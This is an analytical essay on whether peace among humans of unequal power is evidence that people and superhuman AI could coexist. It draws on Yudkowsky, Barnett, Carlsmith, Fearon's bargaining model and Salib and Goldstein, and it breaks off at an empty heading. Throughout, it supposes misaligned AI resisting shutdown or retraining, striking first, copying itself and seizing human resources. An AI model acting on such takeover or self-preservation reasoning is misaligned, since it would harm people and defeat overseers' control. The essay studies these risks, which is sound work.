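# The narrow range of human ability and the possible gap between humans and superhuman AI

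## The argument and its two main replies

Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect that AI systems with their own values could coexist with people and with one another, much as people with different values do now. In this debate, pluralism means a lasting state in which agents with different values coexist and none dominates. Part of the writers' evidence is that believers and atheists, or landlords and tenants, disagree deeply but mostly live in peace. One objection is that people differ little from one another in cognitive power, whereas AI systems may come to differ far more from people or from other AI systems. If they do, peace among people is poor evidence that agents of very unequal ability would also live in peace.

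### From human pluralism to AI pluralism

*Clarifying two uses of "alignment"* (Barnett, 2024) states the optimistic inference plainly. The essay distinguishes two reasons an AI might do what a person wants. The AI might share the person's values, or it might be trading. For example, an AI that cares only about paperclips could work for a wage and spend it on paperclips. In the discussion under the essay, Barnett applied the same distinction to people. A diner and a restaurant serve each other's purposes because both gain from the sale, and neither needs to share the other's values. In the strict sense, then, people are largely misaligned with one another, yet most of the time they are not at war, even where some have far more power than others. Barnett considered this relevant to whether a world full of misaligned AI systems would also be peaceful.

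Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in the same exchange that most people at least have no wish to see strangers suffer, and that the values of future AI systems may differ from ours more than people's values differ from each other. This worry about values is separate from the argument about the human range, and would remain even if no AI ever became more capable than its makers.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) make a more scholarly form of the inference in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*. They doubt that rational agents would agree on a single ethics if they talked for long enough. They argue that practical devices such as courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold a divided society together, and they want AI systems to fit into the same arrangements. They include coercion among these devices, giving the example of the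 US federal government enforcing desegregation against local resistance. But coercion works only while the enforcer is stronger than whoever resists, so the proposal depends on how strong AI systems become. LawAI, a legal research institute, has published a related proposal to give highly autonomous AI systems basic private-law rights, especially contract rights, because such rights already let firms and states with conflicting goals avoid damaging fights.

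### The counterargument

The counterargument turns on two terms. Capability is how well a person or system performs cognitive tasks, measured task by task. Power is the ability to get what one wants when others resist, and it depends on resources, allies and position as well as on capability. The argument then runs:

1. People lie close together in capability. On most tasks the human range, meaning the span from low to the highest human performance, is narrow.
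2. AI systems could lie far above that range.
3. A large gap in capability gives a large gap in power.
4. Pluralism among people depends on rough parity of power, a state in which each side could impose serious costs on the other, though they are not exactly equal.

Therefore pluralism among people is weak evidence that pluralism would last between people and AI systems, or among AI systems of very unequal capability.

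Premises 1 and 4 offer an explanation of peace among humans, and premises 2 and 3 give reasons to think that the explanation will not apply between humans and superhuman AI. Premise 4 also has support from outside the pessimist camp. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, which defends tolerance towards AI systems with unfamiliar values, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith grants that the practical benefits of liberal norms often depend on "broadly comparable levels of power".

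As it stands, the argument overlooks that people with similar abilities can differ greatly in power. A head of state and a night porter may do equally well on any test, but only the head of state commands an army. A defender of the argument can still make the weaker claim that no human is able enough to do without other people. A dictator rules through soldiers and officials who are about as clever as the dictator, and who can refuse orders or unite against the regime. The narrow range of human ability therefore limits how much power one person can exercise without help. An AI far above that range might not need helpers, or might create them by copying itself.

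"Narrow" here also means narrow relative to the possible gap between people and AI. If people differed enormously in capability and still lived in peace, there would already be examples of peace across large gaps, which would strengthen the optimistic inference. The gap between people and AI might still be larger than any of those.

### Yudkowsky's scale of intelligence

Premises 1 and 2 draw on a diagram by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences, starts with the everyday scale of intelligence, a line with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. It then redraws the line with a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein crowded near the left end. The line continues past Einstein with nothing marked on it. When Yudkowsky showed the diagram at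 a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far off to the right.

The first of the drawing's two claims is that the distance between any two people is tiny compared with the distance between a person and a chimpanzee. Yudkowsky measures this distance only by how much two brains differ in design. The village idiot's brain has the same parts as Einstein's, including a cerebellum, a hippocampus and a prefrontal cortex, and at most some minor genetic tuning separates the two. This measure is doubtful. Chimpanzees also have all three structures, so the list alone does not show that they are far from us. A small difference in design also does not guarantee a small difference in what a brain can do.

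The other assertion is that there is a lot of headroom between the best human performance on a task and the best possible performance. Yudkowsky argues from the inefficiency of the brain, which evolved for hunting and competing over food, and which needs full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. This is a fair reason to expect some headroom, but it doesn't show how much. The figures he places far to the right come from science fiction, and he admits to generalising from fictional evidence. They include a computer the size of a planet and the machine in a Douglas Adams novel that deduces the existence of income tax from first principles. The line has no units, so the distances on it are only illustrative.

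Scott Alexander's restatement, in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), adds other measures: the evolutionary work needed to produce the difference, the number of neurons, measurable brain structure, and performance on various tasks. Only performance bears directly on premise 1, and it has to be measured rather than inferred from neuron counts, since people with much the same number of neurons may still perform very differently.

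Some readers have taken the drawing as a forecast that AI will cross the human range almost at once. *The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, distinguishes the width of the range from the effort developers need to cross it. *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, by the same group, rejects the inference that AI will cross the range quickly because human brains are similar. The argument about pluralism does not require a quick crossing. If AI slowly became far more capable than humans, the same gap would eventually open, although other people would have more time to catch up or take precautions.

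A deeper objection is to ranking minds along one dimension at all. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) criticizes this habit, which places narrow AI below people and superintelligence above them. An AI may be far better than people at one task and worse than a child at another, in which case it has no single place in the ranking. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answer a version of this objection in *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that if one sibling composes better music and the other writes better novels, there may be no way to say which is smarter, but they think it silly to call the two equal if one is better at a single thing and the other at two thousand. Their argument requires only that AI will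 overtake people at skills of immense practical importance.

This is a sounder basis than the line, and it is why capability has to mean performance on each task. Superintelligence is then an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. But pocket calculators have been better than everyone at multiplication for decades without gaining power over anyone, so a defender of premise 3 must say which tasks give an AI power and whether AI will be far ahead of humans on those.

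### The restatement of 2025

The book relies less on the drawing. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares hold that intelligence is the special power that made humans dominant on Earth, and that a greater intelligence would take over that position. They use the analogy of Stockfish, a chess program. One can be sure that it will beat any human player without being able to predict its moves. They add that even an AI no cleverer than a "moderately genius human" would outcompete people, because it could think faster, work without rest and copy itself almost instantly, whereas a human takes about twenty years to reach adulthood. This makes their case depend less on how far AI can surpass the smartest humans, since a very large number of fast, coordinated geniuses would be formidable even if none were smarter than Einstein.

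Yudkowsky and Soares reply directly to hopes for pluralism in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another page of the supplement. They argue that several AI systems could keep something like property rights among themselves and still take people's property, just as people respect one another's property but don't consider a farmer a thief for collecting a hen's eggs. They imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, and predict that the human residents would soon hold the real power despite those laws.

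Barnett had already answered comparisons with animals by arguing that mice cannot make contracts and share no legal tradition with people, whereas people could do both with AI. The mouse city example therefore mixes a gap in capability with an inability to bargain. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in effect, that people could likewise be unable to join bargains among AI systems. Those systems might inspect each other's workings to check that a promise is sincere, or jointly build a successor they all trust. People would lack the skill to take part in such deals or to tell an honest design from a fraudulent one.

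They also point out that people did not respect the property of people from other cultures until fairly recently. The example supports premise 4, since the weaker parties lost their land. It fits less well with an emphasis on intelligence, because the conquerors and the conquered had the same kind of brain and differed in things like weapons and organisation.

### Capability, power and two different gaps

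"AI as Normal Technology" (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, disagrees with believers in superintelligence about the step from capability to power. It divides intelligence into "distinct underlying concepts, capability and power" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025) and expects control to remain mainly with people and organisations. According to dkalish's commentary *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, one camp treats a more capable model as almost automatically more powerful, while Narayanan and Kapoor do not take that step for granted. They look for safety in institutions and incentives. An AI may be brilliant at planning and have no bank account, legal standing or access to machinery. Unless its defenders supply a further argument, premise 3 simply assumes that such an AI could use its brilliance to acquire them.

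"Capability gap" can mean the gap between AI and people or the gap between one AI system and another, and the two can vary independently. Human pluralism is a good guide only where both gaps are small. If AI systems are close to each other and far above people, they may have strong reasons to keep law among themselves but no reason to include people in it. If one system is far above everything else, it does not need law. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is hard to predict whether a single dominant AI will emerge. They count any amount of machinery as a single AI if its parts do not seriously compete with each other, even if it runs many copies.

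Having many AI systems therefore does not in itself protect people. In *What if there are lots of different AIs?* Yudkowsky and Soares write that a thousand systems with a thousand odd goals would not help people if none of those goals included people. They allow that if one system in ten cared about humanity in the right way, those systems might bargain for a share of the future on humanity's behalf, but they think developers are nowhere near that rate of success.

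### Diffusion and saturation

The two main replies dispute the middle of the argument, not its account of human peace. Diffusion, the spread of a capability from those who first have it to others, is a reply to premise 2. Rivals copy methods, employees change firms, and some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. If the lag (the time a follower takes to reach a leader's current level) stays short, and progress during it is modest, nobody gets far ahead for long.

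Diffusion by itself, though, closes the gap between AI systems without improving the unaided human brain. It can restore parity between people and AI only if people can direct the systems that spread, so that the balance is among people equipped with AI. Defenders of this reply therefore assume that the systems serve their owners, which is a large part of what the pessimists deny.

The saturation reply to premise 3 is that, past some point, more capability adds little further power or value. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can play perfectly, and a superintelligence could do no better than draw against the child. Chess leaves much more room for skill, which is why Stockfish beats everyone. Someone who relies on saturation can grant that AI will far surpass people at most cognitive tasks but deny that this will add much power or value, because outcomes in politics or war depend heavily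 on chance, materials, or slow trial and error.

The outcome depends on where the saturation point lies. If extra capability stops bringing an advantage a little above the human level, people keep enough power to matter. If it stops only far above that level, the likely beneficiaries are the AI systems that have reached that point, which would be about equal to one another and still well ahead of people.

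### What the argument would remove

Even if both replies fail, the argument supports only the modest conclusion that peace among people is little or no evidence of future peace between people and AI. Suppose someone gives even odds to lasting peace between people and AI, then raises the estimate to four in five after considering how well people with different values get along. They have treated the human record as evidence that multiplies the odds by four. If they accept the whole argument, they will put that multiplier back to about one and return to even odds. The four premises give them no reason to lower the estimate further, for example to one in ten.

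The conclusion that AI will dominate also requires that AI systems have aims that conflict with human ones, that they act on those aims when they can, and that nobody stops them in time. Yudkowsky and Soares defend such claims on other grounds, chiefly that training does not reliably produce the aims its designers intend. Barnett also has reasons for hope that do not rest on the human record, for instance that a takeover may fail and ruin whoever attempts it, and that trade usually costs less than war. A wide enough gap in ability would weaken these reasons too, since a takeover attempt against a much weaker opponent is less likely to fail, but the extent depends on how much power the gap confers.

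## Why rough equality of power restrains people, and what a large gap changes

Premise 4, that pluralism among people depends on rough parity of power, is much older than AI. Philosophers used it to explain why people need laws and are willing to obey them. Political scientists and economists have since described more precisely what a peaceful settlement looks like when one side is far stronger than the other. They argue that peace can survive a large gap in power, but that the weaker side may get very little.

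### Hobbes, Hume and Hart on equality

Thomas Hobbes gave the classic argument that people are roughly equal in power in chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651). He granted that some people are plainly stronger or quicker than others, but thought the differences too small to make anyone safe, because even the weakest person can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others in the same danger. He thought people were even more equal in mental ability, because practical judgement comes mostly from experience, which everyone gains alike over time.

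Hobbes, however, argued that equality leads to war. People of equal ability have equal hope of getting what they want, so two people who want the same thing become enemies, and with no common power over them they live in constant danger. Equality promotes peace only indirectly. Since nobody can expect to win such a war for good, everybody has a reason to accept a sovereign who will end it. An AI that expected to win would not have that reason to submit.

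In section III of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought that humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice, strictly speaking, and that they could keep property only as long as we allowed it. If AI systems became strong enough, people would be the weak creatures and would depend on the AI's kindness. Hume did not think such kindness very reliable. He remarked that Europeans, tempted by their superiority over Native Americans, had treated them without justice or even humanity.

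In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart listed "approximate equality" among the plain facts about people that any workable legal system has to reflect. Nobody is powerful enough to dominate others for long without help, and even the strongest have to sleep, so everyone gains more from mutual restraint than they give up. Hart added that if a few people had been immensely stronger than the rest and better able to do without sleep, they might have gained much from aggression and little from compromise. An AI that never tires and can copy itself comes close to this description.

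Hart also discussed a real case of great inequality, that between states. He thought this inequality was one reason international law lacks an organised system of sanctions like that of domestic law. Yet international law exists, and many small states live beside much larger ones. Either inequality weakens restraint without destroying it, or even the smallest state can still inflict serious losses on a conqueror. In all three writers' accounts, the strong hold back because they could get hurt.

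Carlsmith accepts much of this but does not dismiss liberal norms between people and AI. There may well be crucial stages on the way to very advanced AI when people and AI systems have comparable power, at least in expectation. During those stages, tolerance could give AI systems with unfamiliar values a reason to work with people on a settlement that both consider fair, and nobody would have to trust a single concentration of power, human or artificial. Carlsmith leaves the details to later work. Much depends on whether such a settlement would last once the two sides no longer had comparable power.

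### The bargaining model of war

The standard tool for such questions comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). Fearon starts from the fact that war destroys lives and resources, so whatever the outcome, both sides would have done better to agree on it beforehand. To explain a war, we therefore have to show what kept the two sides from finding a bargain they both preferred to fighting, not just that one side expected to gain from the war.

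Suppose an AI side and a human side both want a prize worth 1, such as control over all the resources in dispute. If they fight, the AI side wins the whole prize with probability p. Whoever wins, the AI side loses c_A by fighting and the human side loses c_H. The AI side's expected gain from war is therefore p − c_A, and the human side's is 1 − p − c_H.

Now suppose that a peaceful deal gives people a share x and the AI side the rest, 1 − x. People will accept if x is at least what they expect from war. The AI side will accept if 1 − x is at least p − c_A, or in other words if x is no more than 1 − p + c_A. Both sides therefore prefer the deal to war whenever

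1 − p − c_H ≤ x ≤ 1 − p + c_A.

The distance between the two ends is c_A + c_H. As long as fighting costs anything at all, some deal is better for both sides than war, however unequal they are. The size of the human share is another matter:

| AI's chance of winning (p) | Cost to AI (c_A) | Cost to people (c_H) | Human share in a peaceful deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0 to 0.02 |
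| 0.99 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 to 0.31 |

Between equals, each side gets something near half. When the AI side is almost sure to win with little damage to itself, peace is still possible, but people get at most a fiftieth of the prize and would accept nothing, since they expect to lose by fighting. In the last row, the AI side is just as sure to win but would suffer damage worth almost a third of the prize, so people can hold out for up to 31 per cent. A weak party's main protection is the damage it can do, much as Hobbes supposed. The harm people would suffer themselves gives them no leverage, because it only lowers the smallest share they would accept.

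Premise 4 therefore needs a small correction. Peace is possible without rough equality of power, but pluralism is harder, because a party that can never get more than a fiftieth lives on terms the other side sets.

### Barnett's case for a settlement

Matthew Barnett is optimistic about trade with AI for the same reason. Barnett points out that the United States does better by trading with small nations than by invading and occupying them. An extraordinarily skilled AI could simply earn extraordinary wages. People would start with a great deal of capital and could live on the returns. Barnett is not certain of a settlement, and has put the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at about 5 per cent if transformative AI arrives this century.

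The obvious reply is that the reasoning that makes a settlement likely also makes people's share of it small. Neither side has a selfish reason to accept less than it could get by walking away, and the AI side can walk away to war. As its chance of winning approaches 1, the upper limit on what people can get approaches c_A, the cost they can impose. So owning capital at the start is not enough to keep it safe. If people own half of everything and the upper limit is 2 per cent, something other than their own strength has to protect the remaining 48 per cent.

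Barnett suggests that the rule of law could protect people, because AI systems would want it for their own sake. Each generation of AI will eventually become obsolete, so it has a reason to oppose any practice of robbing the obsolete, including people. This incentive is real, but it lasts only while AI systems distrust their successors. Once they can build successors that share their aims, they no longer have reason to fear being overtaken, though people still do.

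Barnett has also suggested that people might be well off with a very small fraction of the total. That could be true if AI had already made the total enormously larger, but people need land and food from the start. Eight billion people living as densely as the population of Bangladesh, at roughly 1,300 per square kilometre, would occupy about six million square kilometres, or some 4 per cent of the Earth's land. Farming now uses about a third of the Earth's land. These resources would be most useful to an AI trying to expand quickly at the beginning, since early delays compound. Keeping people alive might therefore require it to give up a good deal in the first decades, when they would need the protection, even if it gave up almost nothing in the long run.

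People could try to deter an AI from conquest by threatening to destroy the resources in dispute. The AI would have to believe the threat, even though carrying it out would also destroy what people live on. People would also have to be able to reach enough of those resources, which is doubtful if the AI already runs in too many places for anyone to switch it off.

### Why a deal might fail

The model shows that a mutually acceptable deal exists, but not that the parties will reach it. Fearon gives two main reasons why rational parties might fail to reach one. They may have private information about their strength and a motive to bluff, or they may be unable to commit themselves to the terms. He finds a third reason, that some prizes cannot be divided, less convincing because one side can usually compensate the other with something else.

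If two sides disagree about their relative strength, there can be no deal that both would accept. Suppose that the total to be shared is 1, and that each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. If the AI side puts its chance of winning at 0.99 and people put it at 0.5, the AI side will insist on at least 0.89 and people on at least 0.4, which adds up to 1.29. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* gives several reasons to expect such disagreement. Benchmark scores do not translate into odds of victory, and there would be no record of earlier wars between people and AI. Some people may also assume that AI can only ever be an obedient tool, and so treat their own victory as certain.

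Barnett has objected, in discussion, that people are already irrational about one another and yet are mostly at peace. This is fair, though people have also had a long time to learn what each other's armies can do. This danger is also smaller when one side is overwhelmingly stronger and both know it, because they have little left to disagree about. Uncertainty about who would win comes from rough parity, and to that extent Hobbes was right that equality leads to conflict.

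The problem of commitment is harder, because it can arise even when both sides know everything relevant. Suppose the prize is worth 1 in each of ten years, and the winner of a war in the first year keeps it for all ten. In that year the sides are equal and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, so people can expect 5 − 0.1 = 4.9 from attacking at once. If they wait, the AI side's chance of winning rises to 0.99 and it would lose little by fighting. From then on, people can secure no more than about 0.02 a year. Even if the AI side gives up the whole first-year prize, people get only 1 + 9 × 0.02 = 1.18 by waiting. Both sides would prefer an equal division every year, worth 5 to each, to a war. But people can't hold the AI side to that division after the first year, so they do better to attack.

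Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power can make bargaining break down in several kinds of commitment problem between states. Goldstein argues that AI is especially likely to produce such shifts, because its abilities grow with investment and sometimes appear suddenly, and because it may begin to improve itself. Gradual shifts are less dangerous because the parties can adjust the terms as they go, so one of his recommendations is to cap increases in AI capability. He also observes that some bargains would themselves shift power. An AI that accepted an off-switch would become weaker, as would people who let an AI improve itself.

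This bears on the stages of comparable power that Carlsmith hopes to use. If both sides expect their rough equality to end soon, it gives them little reason for restraint and may even give them a reason to strike first. Such a stage helps only if people can use it to set up something that will still bind a much stronger AI later. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* raises the possibility that advanced AI systems could make credible commitments that people cannot, and could use them in bargaining with each other. That would make peace among AI systems easier, but it would help people only if they could check the commitments themselves.

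### Trade and the middle range of power

So far, the only benefit of peace has been avoiding the losses of war. Peace may also be valuable because the two sides can trade. Let g be the value to the AI side of future trade with people. If the AI side attacks, it now loses g as well as c_A, so the upper limit on the human share rises to 1 − p + c_A + g. If g is large, people could do well even against an AI that was certain to beat them without losses from the fighting.

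*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) builds a legal proposal on this idea. It starts from the present situation, in which AI systems are property. Owners will want to shut down or retrain any system with the wrong goals, and a capable system will have an incentive to prevent this. In the paper's illustrative figures, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which attacking is the better choice for each side whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had.

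Their remedy is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage. Both parties gain a little from each contract, and many years of such exchanges could make peace worth more than the 5,000 that a successful surprise attack would bring. Neither side would then gain by attacking a peaceful partner, so cooperation would be a stable choice. Fear could still ruin the arrangement, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack as well. Promising AI systems only that nobody will switch them off would not have the same effect, because that transfers value from people to AI without creating any, and people would be tempted to break the promise.

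Salib and Goldstein make their case only for AI systems of moderate power, which have some chance of escaping human control but would run a serious risk in an all-out conflict. They distinguish these from low-power systems such as GPT-4, which people can reliably control whatever their goals, and high-power systems, which could reliably overpower humanity. They write that if the first AI systems people considered for rights were already high-power, granting the rights would make no difference. Goldstein similarly limits his own use of the bargaining model, which he thinks does not apply to people who step on ant-hills.

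They think the middle range is very wide, and that even a superintelligence might fall inside it. An AI would be indifferent to the losses from a war only if it could win using trivial resources, and so quickly that people had no time to destroy anything. It would be indifferent to trade only if it had no better use for its own time than the work people could do for it. Here they rely on comparative advantage, the principle that a party can gain by hiring someone who is worse than itself at everything. Suppose an AI earns 1,000 an hour from research, so it loses 1,000 in earnings if it spends an hour maintaining its own servers. If a person needs ten hours to do the same maintenance, the AI gains by hiring that person at any wage below 100 an hour.

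As safeguards, though, they would deny AI systems any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely, or keep their activities private, and would consider forbidding them to improve at tasks where people are still better. Without such limits, a moderate-power system could use its earnings to become a high-power one, and would then have no reason to go on cooperating. So on their view, law can keep the peace between people and AI if it also keeps the gap from growing too wide, which comes close to conceding premise 4. Somebody also has to be strong enough to enforce those limits.

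### A stronger AI with reasons to hold back

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) imagines an AI that cares nothing for people and wants zinc, which people own, to make paperclips. If a government can credibly punish theft, the AI will buy the zinc. Thompson then asks what else might keep the AI from taking everything if the government had no power to punish it.

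Rivals can supply one. If several equally strong AI systems control different areas, people can move their mines and workshops away from the greediest. An AI that wants to keep them has to be content with skimming. This depends on the AI systems being close to each other in power and not colluding, so it uses parity among them to protect people who have none. (How long rivals would stay close is a question about the spread of capabilities.)

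A single AI without rivals might still hold back because it has a lasting stake in what people produce. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure autocrat taxes his subjects moderately so that they have a reason to go on working. Let S be what the AI gets in the first year by seizing everything, s what it can take in each later year from a ruined population, and T what it gets every year from moderate taxes. Let δ be the value it places on a unit of zinc next year compared with a unit now. The AI will prefer to tax if

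δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

For example, with S = 10, T = 4 and s = 1, it will tax if δ is at least two thirds. Thompson expects an AI to be patient enough because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan.

In the last case, which Thompson adapts from Peter Leeson's study of banditry in precolonial west central Africa, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People produce only enough to live on, so that there is little to steal, and the AI has to pay in advance for anything more. Thompson concludes from the three cases that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted.

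The payoffs in the last case do not fit Thompson's claim that people fare worse at each step. When the AI pays in advance, people receive the full benefit of trade, their best payoff anywhere in the model. This result depends on the assumption that the AI can trade, steal or leave people alone, but cannot threaten them until they produce more. A much stronger party would normally be able to make such threats, and people could then no longer protect themselves by staying poor.

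A bigger problem is that the taxation model assumes human output stays worth having. It requires T to be greater than s, meaning that a living, working population yields more each year than a ruined one. Suppose the AI can seize the mines and get 5 a year by running them with its own machines. Then s = 5 and T = 4, and the condition fails for every value of δ below 1. In this case patience makes ruining people more attractive, because a patient AI gives more weight to the higher income in later years. Even a far-sighted AI would therefore have reason to ruin people if it could use their land and energy better than they can.

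Thompson anticipates this worry in a footnote and answers it, like Salib and Goldstein, with comparative advantage. But comparative advantage ensures only that human work has some value, which may be less than the cost of what people consume. In the example of the servers, the AI would pay up to $100 an hour for human help because its only alternative was to give up an hour of research. If it can instead run another copy of itself for $5 an hour, it will pay a person no more than 50 cents for an hour of the same work, which may be too little to live on. When tractors arrived, horses could still pull as well as before, but feeding them came to cost more than their work was worth, and farmers kept far fewer of them.

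Salib and Goldstein partly accept this point. They grant that if the AI is short of something people need to stay alive, such as energy, keeping people alive may not be worth it to the AI. They argue, though, that a very capable AI could end the shortage, for instance by building fusion reactors. It might, but an AI with unlimited ambitions would soon run short of something else, and people would probably be using some of that too.

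Even where Thompson's model works as intended, it is a stronger argument against extermination than for pluralism. Thompson calls the untouchable AI with a lasting stake in human output a "rational autocrat", and allows that it might equally be a rational slave-owner, who provides food, medical care and education because they raise output. People under such a regime would be alive and perhaps comfortable, but the AI would still dominate them.

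### Sparing the weak without being forced

This all assumes that only self-interest restrains the strong, but much of ordinary life suggests otherwise. Parents do not decide how to treat an infant by weighing the harm it could do to them. Barnett makes a similar point about retired people and small nations. The strong do not regularly take these groups' property, which would need explaining if power alone decided how people treat each other.

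Part of the explanation is that such groups have powerful friends. Retired people vote, have grown-up children, and live under laws that younger people expect to need one day. Small nations have allies. Animals are a better test, because they can neither retaliate nor make contracts, and few people will defend them. People protect some animals at real expense but keep billions of others in factory farms. Hume's distinction seems about right here, because people feel some obligation to be gentle but meet it unevenly, and less readily when cruelty is profitable.

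Carlsmith calls the trait that would be needed "niceness", which means giving others' preferences some weight for their own sake, even without sharing them. He illustrates it with an interview in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by very slow aliens, whose society he wanted to change. Yudkowsky accepted that Fridman, being nice, would not simply kill them all to escape. But Yudkowsky thinks this sort of niceness is peculiar to humans, or at least to evolved creatures, and that AI systems will not have it by default in any form we would like. Carlsmith replies only that this may be so, because his essay is about how people should behave.

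If AI systems did have the trait, even a weak form of it might matter a lot. In the bargaining model, an AI that minds harming people loses an extra amount, m, when it attacks, so the most it would concede becomes 1 − p + c_A + g + m. Suppose that it is certain to win, that it would lose nothing else by fighting, and that people have nothing to sell. If it regards their destruction as a loss worth 5 per cent of the prize, it will still give up as much as 5 per cent to avoid it. This could be much more than people could extract by force, and unlike their other sources of leverage, it need not shrink as the gap grows.

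Not every kind of benevolence would keep people safe. An AI devoted to producing as much pleasure as possible would be benevolent in a sense, but Carlsmith observes that, if it were powerful enough, it might want to use the atoms in human bodies for something that produces pleasure more efficiently. People would be safer with an AI that respected what belongs to others, including their lives. Carlsmith imagines a community of law-abiding people who are ordinary except that they love paperclips. They gradually become richer and more influential than everyone else combined, and he stipulates that they still respect everyone's rights. Their neighbours remain safe and prosperous, although most of the resources of the future go into paperclips, which Carlsmith would consider a catastrophic waste.

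The stipulation protects the neighbours in the way that rough equality of power protects people in Hobbes and Hart. Nothing forces the paperclip lovers to keep to the law once they are strong enough to ignore it, so the neighbours are safe only because of what the paperclip lovers value. Pluralism was attractive as a model for AI because it did not seem to require shared values, but it requires some if one side is far stronger. AI systems could still want very different things from people, but they would have to share at least the human reluctance to take from those who cannot resist, and somebody would have to make sure they did before the gap opened.

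## How much people differ in cognitive ability

Premise 1 is that people differ little in how well they perform cognitive tasks. This is different from the rough equality described by Hobbes and Hart, who meant that nobody is strong enough to be safe from everyone else. Psychologists have measured cognitive performance for more than a century, and their estimates of the gap between the best and the worst range from less than twofold to more than twentyfold. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in what they chose to measure.

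### Why IQ does not answer the question

IQ scores, the obvious measure of cognitive ability, only rank people. Test designers give the same questions to a large sample, put the results in order, and convert each rank into a score. They choose the scores to follow the bell-shaped normal curve, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15, so the bell shape is not a discovery about intelligence. Someone with an IQ of 130 has done better than about 98 per cent of people of the same age, but the score doesn't show how much better, just as the finishing order of a race doesn't show whether the winner was a second or an hour ahead.

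IQ also has no true zero, and its average of 100 is only a convention. A person with an IQ of 160 is therefore not 60 per cent more intelligent than average, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. Someone three standard deviations above the average has an IQ of 145, and someone three below has an IQ of 55, a ratio of 2.6. If the designers had chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same two people would score 800 and 200, a ratio of 4. "Twice as intelligent" therefore has no definite meaning, and neither does calling the human range "narrow" without specifying what it is compared with.

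### Shared brain design

Yudkowsky compared the differences between human brains with the difference between a human brain and a chimpanzee's. The best argument that all people share one design comes from evolutionary psychology. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, start from the fact that building a complex organ takes hundreds or thousands of genes. A child gets half its genes from each parent, in a more or less random mixture. If the genes for a complex mental mechanism differed from person to person, hardly any child would inherit a complete set.

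Suppose the machinery needs 100 genes, and 90 per cent of people have the right version of each. If people inherit these versions independently, only about one person in 38,000 has all 100, and that person's children will probably lack some of them. Natural selection cannot build up complex machinery that parents rarely pass on intact, so any complex mental equipment that evolved must depend on genes that practically everyone has. This applies across the sexes too, because men and women carry nearly all the same genes, and a genetic switch determines which of them the body uses.

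The same reasoning limits how far one person's cognitive ability can exceed everyone else's. A random mutation may make one part work slightly better, but a new design needs matching changes in many parts at once. These almost never occur together by chance, so no child has a mental organ that everyone else lacks. Engineers do not face this limit. Tooby and Cosmides point out that a designer who makes a major change to one part of a car or a computer usually changes other parts to fit. AI developers can do the same.

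Tooby and Cosmides expect people to differ in degree in nearly every feature of the mind, including verbal skill and memory. They suggest imagining identical brains that each receive 10,000 microscopic lesions and a few larger ones, all at random. These brains would still share a single design but could differ a good deal in ability. Differences in degree can also be important. For example, one of the most obvious differences between human and chimpanzee brains is that ours are about three times as large.

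AI Impacts makes a similar point by imagining a yard full of rocket cars, all built to the same design. Some reach hundreds of miles an hour, while others barely move because of faults such as a broken fuel tank. Mending the tank takes an afternoon, but designing the car took generations. The cleverest people may be like the fast cars, which share the slow ones' design but are in better condition.

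Harmful mutations would keep producing such differences in condition. Each generation adds new ones and natural selection removes them only gradually, so every population carries a stock of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that each child has on average 0.2 new harmful mutations affecting the brain, and that each mutation reduces the number of children its carrier has by 1 per cent. The stock will grow until the average person carries 20, because selection then removes 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 per person each generation, as many as arise. By chance, about one person in fifty will carry 11 or fewer, and about one in fifty will carry 30 or more. If each mutation lowers performance at some task by 3 per cent, the first group will do at least about 1.8 times as well as the second.

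This result does not depend on how hard it would be to design a better brain. People would differ in performance either way, because parts of a machine are easy to break and hard to improve. Similar brains are also weak evidence of similar performance. AI Impacts notes that people's bodies have nearly identical designs, yet the fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones.

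### Ratios on tasks that have a zero

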